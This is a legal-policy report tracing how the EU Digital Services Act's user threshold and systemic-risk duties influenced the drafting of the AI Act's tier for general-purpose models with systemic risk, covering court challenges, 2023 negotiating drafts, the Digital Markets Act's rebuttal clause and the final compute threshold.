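# The Digital Services Act's User Threshold and Systemic-Risk Rules as a Precedent for the EU AI Act

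## How the Digital Services Act singles out the largest services

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's law on online intermediaries, platforms and search engines. Its heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, whose providers must look for "systemic risks" to society in their own products and reduce them. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has its own top tier for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The shared phrase suggests that this tier was based on the DSA's, although a model's place in it depends mainly on how much computation went into the model rather than on how many people use it. Negotiators in 2023 also considered a 45-million-user threshold for AI, and in August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT under the DSA.

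This report uses several technical terms. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products; some 2023 drafts called it a "foundation model". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used to train a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Reach is how widely people use a service or model, measured in end users or business users. Designation is the Commission decision that places a service or model in the top tier. A presumption is a rule that treats a legal condition as met once a service or model passes a numerical threshold, though companies can contest some presumptions. A delegated act is a supplementary rule that the Commission adopts under a power in the law, for instance to update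 a figure without amending the law itself. In a trilogue, the European Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission negotiate a law's final text. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, is a competition-style law on "gatekeeper" platforms that was passed in the same year as the DSA and is easily confused with it.

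### From a user count to a designation

Article 33 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines the top tier as online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million "monthly active recipients" in the Union and that the Commission has designated. The threshold equals a tenth of the EU's population. If the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level (about 22 million people), the Commission must adopt a delegated act resetting the threshold to 10% of the new total, rounded to whole millions.

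Providers must count their own users and, at least once every six months, publish on their site or app the average number of monthly active users in the EU over the past six months. The Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the provider's home country, can ask for a more recent figure and the data behind it. If the coordinator has reason to think that a service has passed the threshold, it must tell the Commission.

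The definition of a user is broad. Anyone who sees or hears something on the platform once in the period counts, even if they don't click, buy anything or have an account. A person who uses both the website and the app should be counted only once, where possible. People who only come across a platform's content through another company's links or search results do not count, and providers may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking. These rules are in some tension, because the legislators wanted a count of unique people but did not require anyone to track individuals. They allowed the Commission to set a common method by delegated act, but did not oblige it to do so. In September 2025 the fashion retailer Zalando was still complaining of "the current absence of a common methodology", as Euronews (2025) reported.

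After consulting the member state where the provider is established, the Commission "shall" designate any service that reaches the user threshold, so it has no discretion over whether to do so. It can rely on the provider's published figure, on data it has requested, or on any other information it holds. If it relies on anything other than the published figure, the provider has 10 working days to respond. The Commission can designate a service even if the provider has published no figure.

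The special duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its designation. The Commission must end the designation if the service stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. It decided on 27 May 2025 to end the designation of the pornography site Stripchat on this basis. At the end of July 2026, designations were in force for 24 platforms and 2 search engines, according to the DSA Observatory's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* (2026).

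### Why reach stands in for risk

The European Parliament and Council gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU statute. Very large services facilitate public debate and trade and influence how people get information, so the risks they create for society can differ in both scale and effect from those of smaller services. Once a service's users make up a significant share of the population, its systemic risks may have a disproportionate impact in the Union. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) similarly describes these platforms as having the widest reach "and therefore the most potential for impact".

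This argument is about how many people are exposed to a risk. If a flaw in a recommendation system harms one user in a thousand, it harms 45,000 people on a service at the threshold and 500 on a service with half a million users. The bigger service is not necessarily more dangerous for each person on it, and a small forum can severely harm its few members. The legislators called 45 million an "operational threshold", which seems accurate. Recital 76 contains no calculation showing that systemic risk begins at 10% of the population rather than at 5% or 20%.

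Lawmakers were also concerned that network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join) could push a platform into the largest tier within a short time. Regulators may therefore require more frequent user counts from a platform that is growing quickly. High turnover or market capitalisation can be a warning sign of such growth and lead to closer monitoring, but designation depends only on the number of users.

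### What the tier requires

Article 34 obliges providers to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. It lists four groups:

- the dissemination of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech or offers of counterfeit goods;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including human dignity, privacy, data protection, free expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
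- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being.

For every risk group except illegal content, a provider must assess foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. The first assessment is due on the day the duties begin. The provider must then do another at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. It must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and the recitals suggest asking how many people a harm could affect and whether it could be reversed. The provider must also examine its recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices, as well as manipulation by fake accounts or bots.

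Article 35 requires the provider to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks its assessment has found. The article lists options such as redesigning the interface, adapting algorithms, adding moderators and verifying users' ages. It also lists prominent marking of deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. The provider keeps much of the choice over which measures to use, so the rest of the regime consists largely of ways to check that choice.

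Article 37 requires the provider to pay for an independent audit each year. The auditors may not have sold the provider non-audit services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than 10 years running, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. Their opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the provider has one month to set out how it will act on the recommendations or justify not doing so. The provider must publish the results of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit, but may cut confidential passages from the public version.

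Article 40 also gives vetted researchers, who must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, access to internal data to study systemic risks and the measures against them. The provider can ask the coordinator to amend a request only if it does not have the data or if handing them over would create significant vulnerabilities in security or in the protection of trade secrets. Regulators can demand that a platform explain the design and logic of its algorithms.

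The Commission supervises compliance with these rules and charges the companies an annual fee for it under Article 43. The fee is proportionate to each service's user numbers and capped at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income, so a company with €10 billion in net income would pay at most €5 million. The Commission can also demand information, inspect premises, order interim measures, and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for intentional or negligent breaches.

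### The threshold in court

Because so much depends on the user threshold, six platforms have challenged their designations before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Zalando and Amazon, whose cases the court decided in 2025, made quite different arguments.

The Commission put Zalando's monthly users at more than 83 million, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, which would have put it below the 45 million threshold. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets outside sellers trade on its site through a "Partner Programme". It based its estimate on the gross value of sales under that programme.

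On 3 September 2025 the General Court accepted part of Zalando's premise. According to the press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), only the Partner Programme makes Zalando an "online platform", because a shop selling its own goods does not host anyone else's information. But the user count includes everyone exposed to outside sellers' information, whether or not they buy. Where Zalando and a partner sold the same product, they shared a single product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing, say, a size. Zalando could not tell which users had seen partners' information, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as exposed. A company that mixes hosted content with its own may therefore have all its users counted if it cannot tell which of them saw the hosted content.

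Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. The appeal's six grounds include claims that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

Amazon had no quarrel with the count. On 17 February 2023 it had itself published a figure above 45 million for its European store, a fact recorded in the General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025). It attacked Article 33 instead, arguing that the threshold and the duties behind it violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The judges dismissed the whole action on 19 November 2025. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2026) goes through the claims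 one by one:

- On the freedom to conduct a business, the judges accepted that the duties interfere with it and may cost a great deal, but found the interference justified.
- On property, they held that administrative burdens do not take the platform away from its owner.
- On equal treatment, they found the distinction by user numbers neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate, since a platform above 45 million can expose a great many people to illegal content.
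- On commercial expression and confidentiality, they accepted that the duties to offer recommendations without profiling, to keep a public archive of advertisements and to open data to researchers impose limits, and held that consumer protection and the prevention of systemic risks justify them.

The judges gave the legislature broad discretion and asked only whether it had made a manifest error. They did not find that 45 million users was the best threshold, or that Amazon's store was in fact dangerous.

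The judges had to decide what "systemic" means because Amazon had borrowed its definition from financial regulation, where a systemic risk spreads through a network of connected institutions. Amazon argued that marketplaces form no such network and so cannot pose a systemic risk. The judges replied that the DSA is concerned with risks to society as a whole, in so far as these could affect "a significant part of the population of the European Union". Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, takes this to be a break with the financial analogy, which lawyers had used to interpret both the DSA and the AI Act, since the test is scale and impact. Palumbo also notes that the number of users is the only criterion for designation, so the Commission need not show that a service actually creates systemic risks, and a service can be designated even if it operates in a single member state. In this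 respect the DSA threshold is stricter than a rebuttable presumption, since a provider above it cannot avoid designation by proving that its service is harmless.

Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, replies that the analogy still holds for the structure of the rules. Financial supervisors also single out a few actors by size, impose heavier duties on them before any harm occurs, and are given wide discretion by the courts. That seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Palumbo says. Amazon lost on the meaning of a word, so the judges did not need to rule on whether the DSA is structured like bank supervision. Palumbo and Stanescu also disagree about the four groups of risks in Article 34. Palumbo infers from the judgment that the list is probably exhaustive, while Stanescu considers the point undecided. Stanescu's view is more convincing, because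 the statute requires providers to "include" the listed risks and the judges were dealing only with the ones relevant to a marketplace.

The Amazon judgment is not final either. Amazon has appealed, as Tar (2026) reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission has also appealed, even though it won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), it argues that the judges should not have let Amazon contest certain provisions of the law in a challenge to its own designation.

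The user count has also led to disputes over the supervisory fee, which depends on it. TikTok and Meta contested their fees for 2023, and the method of counting users was at issue in the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies but provisionally kept their effects in place, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced. Pornhub's operator is challenging the site's designation as a very large online platform (VLOP), claiming that the Commission relied on flawed data, according to *Pornhub asks EU judges to overturn its VLOP status* (Brandstätter, 2025). Stripchat is no longer designated as a VLOP but also wants its original designation annulled. The DSA Observatory listed both cases as pending in July 2026.

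### What the first assessments produced

The Commission made its first designations on 25 April 2023, so the first risk assessments were due in late August of that year. Companies such as TikTok, Amazon and Meta published the first assessments and audits more than a year later, around the end of 2024, according to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025). Officials in Brussels and the national capitals then reviewed them for the European Board for Digital Services, where the Commission and the national coordinators work together. The DSA requires the Board to report every year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on the best practices for addressing them.

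The risks named in the Board's first report include child sexual abuse material, dangerous or counterfeit goods from cosmetics to explosives, threats to minors, and the addictiveness of social media, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE. Platforms' countermeasures include automated systems that spot emojis used as code for illegal drug sales, an example from the official announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. The report draws on the platforms' own assessments, audits and transparency reports, as well as independent research and contributions from civil society.

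Watolla's critique, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), finds that the Board largely compiled and described these outputs and so failed to deliver the risk-based approach that the DSA sets out. The critique starts with how the Board used and documented its sources. Article 35 supports the objection because it requires the Board to provide an "identification and assessment" of the risks, and a catalogue only identifies them. The official announcement partly acknowledges a related gap. Later editions are to include more on best practices as data become available on whether the platforms' measures work. Some of those data are to come from vetted researchers under Article 40.

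## The user thresholds proposed for AI in the 2023 negotiations

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by what people would use it for. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones and transparency rules for some low-risk ones. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications. Its officials mostly had in mind narrow models trained for one task, such as classifying images. A company that built a high-risk product would get the information it needed from its suppliers, and the developer of an underlying model would only have to cooperate.

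A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model can help with homework, screen job applicants and answer medical questions, and any flaw in it passes into every product other companies build on it. Those companies would have carried the legal duties, although they usually cannot see how the developer trained the model. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, describe the attempts to fix this. In 2021 the Slovenian Presidency of the Council wrote into the draft that general-purpose AI did not in itself fall under the law. The French and Czech presidencies then extended high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. Kutterer points out that a provider could have escaped these duties by forbidding such uses in its terms. The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022,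 days after the launch of ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million users by January. Six months after the Council, Parliament voted to impose duties on all foundation models, large or small.

### Parliament's direct import

Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 also adopted the DSA's top tier unchanged. Amendment 740 expanded the list of high-risk uses to include AI systems that recommend user-generated content on social media platforms designated under Article 33 of the DSA. Parliament did not need to set its own threshold, because designation under the DSA would have triggered duties under the AI Act.

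Parliament justified the rule in Amendment 73 on the same grounds as the DSA, namely that platforms with so many users can strongly influence public opinion, elections and online safety. It expected that meeting the AI Act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy would help platforms to assess and mitigate risks under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, and it wanted the DSA's authorities to enforce the rule. The rule covered only social media, so it was narrower than the DSA tier and would have excluded the product recommendations of Amazon and Zalando.

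The final list of high-risk uses includes AI meant to influence elections but not the proposed item on recommender systems. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 25 September to the member states' ambassadors, shows that negotiators had by then agreed on the neighbouring elections item. The recommender item was still marked red, the colour for matters to settle later, and its column for agreed wording was empty. Project DisCo, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, counted the recommender item among the high-risk uses that overlapped with existing rules. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, its statement on the December 2023 deal, gives AI-enabled recommender systems as an example of *minimal* risk. Overlap is a plausible reason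 for the omission, since the DSA already obliges a designated platform to examine its recommender systems, but this is an inference.

### The Presidency's three tiers

Meanwhile the Spanish Presidency was working on a test of reach for AI itself. The Council of the European Union's note of 17 October 2023 (document 13921/23, under the same title as the September note) describes "landing zones" for a compromise. On foundation models and general-purpose AI it contains no draft articles. The Presidency wanted early reactions from the ambassadors before a trilogue on 24 October. It proposed three sets of duties:

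- Providers of all foundation models would document the model and its training, evaluate it with standardised tests, and give companies that build on it the information they need and a chance to test it.
- Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also submit them to regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by outside experts, run a system for assessing and mitigating risks, including systemic ones, and undergo compliance checks by independent auditors or researchers.
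- Providers of general-purpose AI systems "used at scale" in the EU would owe the same external red-teaming and risk management for the system.

A model is the trained network, such as GPT-4, and a system is a product built around it, such as ChatGPT. One company could therefore have had duties for both.

The Presidency suggested a training-compute threshold for very capable models. It gave no figure, but the threshold was to match the most powerful models that developers were likely to release in 2024 and 2025. A provider whose model passed the threshold would have to notify the AI Office, but could argue in the notification that the model was not very capable. In exceptional cases, the Office could include a model below the threshold, particularly if scientists had warned about it. The Presidency also suggested two possible additional measures, the amount of training data and the number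 of high-risk applications built on the model, which would measure reach by products instead of users.

A system would count as used at scale if it had [45 million] registered end users or [10 000] registered business users, by which the Presidency meant developers. Square brackets in EU negotiating papers mark text that is still unsettled, so both numbers were open to discussion. Presumably the business figure was for systems sold to developers and the end-user figure was for consumer products.

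The proposed threshold of 45 million counts registered users, while the DSA's counts active users. The proposal would therefore include people who opened an account once and never returned, but not people who used a chatbot without an account. The DSA does the opposite in both cases. The Presidency thought the calculation "straight-forward" for systems that customers reach through an API, an interface over which their software sends requests to the provider's servers. It had no method yet for systems that developers download as a software library and run themselves. The Commission was to settle the details in implementing acts.

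A provider above the threshold could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the specific risks of wide adoption. More tentatively, the Presidency wrote that lawmakers "could" consider extending the duties to systems below the threshold that were shown to create risks nobody could adequately address at the level of the underlying model.

### Borrowings from DSA practice

The October note mentions the DSA once, in a proposal for the AI Office to vet outside experts as "red-testers" and keep a register from which providers could choose, "building on the model of 'trusted-flaggers' under the DSA". Trusted flaggers are organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise in spotting illegal content, and platforms must deal with their reports first. The analogy is loose because a trusted flagger reports individual items on a service that is already running,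 while a red-tester probes a product for weaknesses, in some cases before release. In both schemes, a public body accredits private experts.

Other proposals resemble the DSA without mentioning it. Independent auditors would check compliance, although the AI Office would organise the checks, whereas under the DSA the platform hires and pays its auditor. Levies on very capable models and on systems at scale could pay for extra staff, much as the supervisory fee does under Article 43 of the DSA. Enforcement would move from national authorities to a body inside the Commission. The Presidency gave the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission had set up to help it enforce the DSA, as an example of such a body, and hoped to share its staff and expertise. The proposals also pair risk assessment with mitigation, as Articles 34 and 35 do, but risk management is so common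 in regulation that this resemblance alone is weak evidence of the DSA's influence.

The Presidency gave examples of systemic risk instead of a definition: risks to life or to public health at large, and damage to democratic processes through massive disinformation. The second example resembles the risks that platforms assess under the DSA.

### Objections to counting users

Google wanted the whole tier for systems at scale removed. In October 2023 it circulated a non-paper (an informal position paper), *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, which calls the number of users "a poor signifier and unstable measure of potential risk". Google argued that a provider knows this number only after release, and that it changes over time. It also argued that a system with few users can do great harm if they make decisions in critical sectors, that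 people with bad intentions will look for a tool that suits them however popular it is, and that millions of people may use a model for trivial tasks. Google conceded that the probability of harm from known risks might rise with the scale of deployment, but held that harmful capabilities come first.

Some of this criticism does not apply to the Presidency's proposal, because user numbers were not its only test. It also had a separate threshold for very capable models, which a provider could calculate before release, and a weak power to cover small systems. The provider of a harmless system with a huge audience could apply for an exemption, but would have to prove its case. The argument about trivial uses applies equally to the DSA, where the legislators accepted that they would cover some large services that do little harm.

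The objection about timing is stronger. ChatGPT reached 100 million users worldwide in about two months, so a system could become very widely used before its provider had to assess its risks. Any threshold based on reach has this lag. Google's objection about fluctuating numbers also had merit, although better drafting could have addressed it. The October note has neither the DSA's six-month average nor its year-long wait before a designation ends.

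Google's best argument was that a single model may run inside hundreds of products made by other companies, so its developer cannot easily count the people who use them, let alone count each person once. The Presidency had avoided most of this difficulty by applying the user figures to systems rather than models. Google proposed instead to classify models by their performance in tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. It admitted that such tests were "not commonly established or defined" and that capability is not the same as risk, so lawmakers could not have written its test into the law that autumn.

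The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), issued on 24 October with the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, is often milder. The signatories did not oppose tiers as such, but complained that fixed metrics would need constant updating and invite circumvention. They aimed this mainly at compute, which in their view did not correlate with a model's capabilities beyond its size, and did not argue separately against the user figures. The Presidency had partly anticipated both complaints by proposing that the Commission could update the compute threshold and the AI Office could include models below it.

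The forum's counterproposal would have dropped size as a criterion. Developers who published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had no further duties. Those who kept their models closed would have needed vetted red-testers, risk management and independent auditors. The counterproposal kept most of the requirements in the October note but changed which developers they applied to. A small company with a closed model would have had the same duties as OpenAI, while the developer of a very powerful open model could have avoided them. That is hard to reconcile with the forum's own call for rules based on risk.

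### The November text

The trilogue of 24 October ended without agreement on foundation models, according to a Council of the European Union note of 24 November 2023. Kohn and van Neerven write that member states' delegations opposed any regulation of foundation models at a Council working group on 9 November, and that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Germany, France and Italy preferred a code of conduct. Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral feared falling further behind American competitors. On 19 November the Commission offered a softer text, which dropped the term "foundation model" and proposed measuring systemic risk, at least initially, by computing power.

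Reach was in the next version. The Council of the European Union's note of 28 November 2023 (document 16097/23) contains full draft articles, and under Article A a general-purpose AI model could enter the top tier in three ways:

- It has high-impact capabilities, which the law would presume if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations.
- It has "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which the law would presume once the provider had made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union.
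- The AI Office decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The separate tier for systems at scale was gone, along with its threshold of 45 million end users. The Presidency gave no reason. One likely explanation is that the user count now applied to models rather than systems, and Google's objection applies fully to models. A developer knows which businesses have signed up for access to its model, but not how many people use the products those businesses make.

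The two routes did not fit together well. The draft defined a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities, and systemic risk as a risk "specific to" those capabilities. Yet Article A allowed a model to qualify on reach alone. A popular model with modest capabilities would then have been a "model with systemic risk" even though its risks were not systemic under the draft's own definition. The DSA avoids this problem because its definition of the tier does not mention capabilities.

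Providers would have had two weeks to notify the Commission after meeting either condition. They could argue in the notification that their model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally posed no systemic risk. The Commission would decide, and could also designate models that providers had not reported. It could update both thresholds through implementing acts.

The duties had also shrunk. Article D required providers in the top tier to help draw up codes of practice, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. It no longer required external red-teaming or independent audits, two of the October proposals that most resembled the DSA. Providers could show compliance by following an approved code of practice.

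### Which law supplied the test

The DSA and the DMA both use the figure of 45 million, so the figure alone is not enough to identify the source of the user thresholds. The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under its Article 3, a company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the internal market, provides a platform service that is an important gateway between business users and end users, and holds an entrenched and durable position.

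The DMA presumes that a company meets the first of these conditions if it offers the same service in at least three member states and had either at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It presumes that the service meets the gateway condition if it has at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the Union. If the service reached both user figures in each of the last three years, the law also presumes an entrenched position.

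| | DSA, Article 33 | DMA, Article 3 | October 2023 note | November 2023 note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End users | 45 million, monthly active | 45 million, monthly active | [45 million], registered | no figure |
| Business users | no figure | 10,000, yearly active | [10 000], registered | 10,000, registered |
| How the figures combine | one figure suffices | both, plus the financial and durability tests | either figure | business users suffice, as does compute |
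| A way out above the threshold | court action only | rebuttal before the Commission | request for exemption | rebuttal before the Commission |

The figure of 10,000 business users shows that the DMA is the closer source. The DSA contains no such number, and a drafter working only from the DSA would have had no reason to count businesses at all. The November wording also suggests the DMA, whose first condition is a "significant impact on the internal market". This is weaker evidence than the number, since the EU bases much of its economic legislation on the internal market and such phrases are common in it.

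The rebuttal clause is the strongest evidence that the November text drew on the DMA. Article 3(5) of the DMA lets a company present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally, although it meets" the thresholds, it does not satisfy the gatekeeper conditions behind them. Article B of the November text repeats this wording but replaces the gatekeeper conditions with systemic risk. The two clauses are unlikely to have been drafted independently. The DMA procedure was also already in use. On 6 September 2023, the Commission designated its first six gatekeepers and, as Kutterer notes, opened four investigations into rebuttals by Microsoft and Apple.

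In the DMA, user figures show that a service is a gateway, while turnover or market value shows impact on the internal market. The November draft combined the phrase about impact on the internal market with the gateway condition's figure of 10,000 business users. This made the test much easier to meet, because a model would not also need 45 million end users, billions in turnover or three years of dominance. The figure also serves a different purpose for AI models. It indicates how many businesses could pass a defect on to their customers, rather than how many depend on a platform and might suffer unfair treatment, which brings it closer to the DSA's concern with exposure.

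The October note does not present any of this as borrowed. It does not mention the DMA, and its only express reference to the DSA concerns trusted flaggers. Press reports at the time tended to compare the plan to the DSA. Before the October trilogue, Gulf News called it "a similar tiered approach" to that law, since both reserve the strictest controls for the largest companies. The comparison is fair for the general structure, but it does not show where the numbers came from, because the story relied on unnamed officials describing a plan that had no written draft yet.

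Kutterer, writing in January 2024 about a leaked compromise of 7 December, similarly compares the structure to the DSA's, with general duties for all and heavier ones for the largest or most capable, and the rebuttal to the DMA's. Kutterer suggests that lawmakers may have allowed a rebuttal because they knew so little about the risks specific to highly capable models. The argument that the rules were borrowed rests on resemblance, and the matching sentence in Article 3(5) of the DMA makes it considerably stronger for the rebuttal. The evidence that the structure came from the DSA is weaker, because legislators have put heavier duties on bigger companies in many fields.

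The compute threshold has a different origin. Kutterer traces it to AI governance research, including a July 2023 paper on regulating frontier models that gave 10^26 operations as an example of a simple cut-off. During the trilogues, negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26 before settling on 10^25. The December compromise kept 10,000 business users as a sign of reach and made the number of registered end users a factor for the Commission to consider, without setting a figure.

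## What the final AI Act kept and what it changed

The final AI Act, adopted in June 2024, regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", in the words of the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). Reach still appears in the definition of systemic risk, two recitals and an annex, but it no longer automatically puts a model in the top tier.

### The definition of systemic risk

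Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and those that use the results.

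The word "or" in the first of these conditions was a late change. In the December 2023 compromise, as Kutterer describes it, a systemic risk had to have both a significant impact due to reach and negative effects on society. A model with few users could hardly have met that test, but it can pose a systemic risk under the adopted text if its potential harm is serious enough.

The interests that Article 3(65) protects overlap with the DSA's four groups of risk, but the AI Act adds a requirement that the risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, whereas the DSA covers a platform's risks regardless of how advanced its technology is. A harm that any ordinary chatbot could cause does not meet this requirement, even if the chatbot has a hundred million users.

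### Two routes into the tier

The European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a model to enter the tier. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts, that the model has equivalent "capabilities or an impact". The November 2023 draft set the compute threshold ten times higher and included a separate route for models with 10,000 business users, which the final article omits.

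Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will. That condition is high-impact capabilities, not the compute figure, so in principle the provider of a small model that matched the best ones on benchmarks would also have to notify. But compute is much easier to apply because it is the only measure with a set number. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out.

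The provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The negotiators modelled this rebuttal clause on the DMA. If the arguments do not persuade the Commission, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. If the Commission itself designated the model using the criteria in Annex XIII, the provider can request a reassessment, but it must wait at least six months after the decision and give objective, detailed and new reasons.

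A platform leaves the DSA's top tier after a year below the user threshold. The AI Act has no equivalent because a model's cumulative training compute cannot fall. A model above the compute threshold can leave the AI Act's top tier only if the Commission accepts its provider's arguments or raises the threshold.

### Where reach ended up

Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it considers designating a model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the first three are the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. The next two are the types of input and output the model handles and its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use.

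The last two criteria concern reach. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which the law presumes once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

The 10,000 figure therefore has a much weaker effect than in the November draft. Reaching it now satisfies one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide.

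It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model as posing systemic risk for its reach alone. Article 51 allows designation for an "impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and recital 111 treats a significant impact on the internal market due to reach as an alternative to those capabilities. But Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot override an article. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues only that reach can be one criterion among others. That is the safer reading, since a provider could plausibly challenge a decision based on user numbers alone.

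The reasons for demoting reach are not documented, as the negotiators met behind closed doors and the recitals do not explain the change. The Commission had proposed in November 2023 to measure systemic risk by compute, at least initially, and Kutterer describes the final deal as guided by both the Commission and the Spanish Presidency. The outcome looks like a compromise between them, with the Commission's trigger in the article and the Presidency's measures of reach in the annex. Two other explanations are guesses. The negotiators may have wanted to remove the November draft's contradiction between a definition based on capabilities and a route based on reach, or they may have accepted Google's objection that a developer cannot easily count its model's users.

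### The two regimes compared

Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, sets four extra duties for providers in the top tier:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, another name for red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office;
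- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These duties apply in addition to those of every general-purpose model provider, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. The Presidency's October 2023 proposal would have required outside experts to do the adversarial testing, but Article 55 lets providers do it themselves.

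The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

| | DSA, top tier | AI Act, top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Unit regulated | an online platform or search engine | a general-purpose AI model |
| Trigger | 45 million average monthly active users in the EU | high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOPs, or a Commission decision |
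| Timing | after wide use | possible before release |
| Rebuttal | none before the Commission | yes, with the notification |
| Risk assessment | yearly, and before critical new features | required, with no fixed interval in Article 55 |
| Independent audit | yearly, at the provider's expense | none |
| Researcher access | vetted researchers can request internal data | none |
| Fee | yearly, up to 0.05% of worldwide net income | none |
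| Supervisor | the Commission, with national coordinators | the Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Several other differences between the two laws' systemic-risk rules arise because the DSA's rules apply to services and the AI Act's apply to models. An operator can count the users of its service, but the service may switch between several models without users noticing. It is therefore hard to tell from ChatGPT's user numbers how many people use any particular version of GPT.

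The AI Act allows a rebuttal because 10^25 operations is only evidence of capabilities that might create systemic risk, and that evidence can mislead, whereas under the DSA, 45 million users is itself the legal test.

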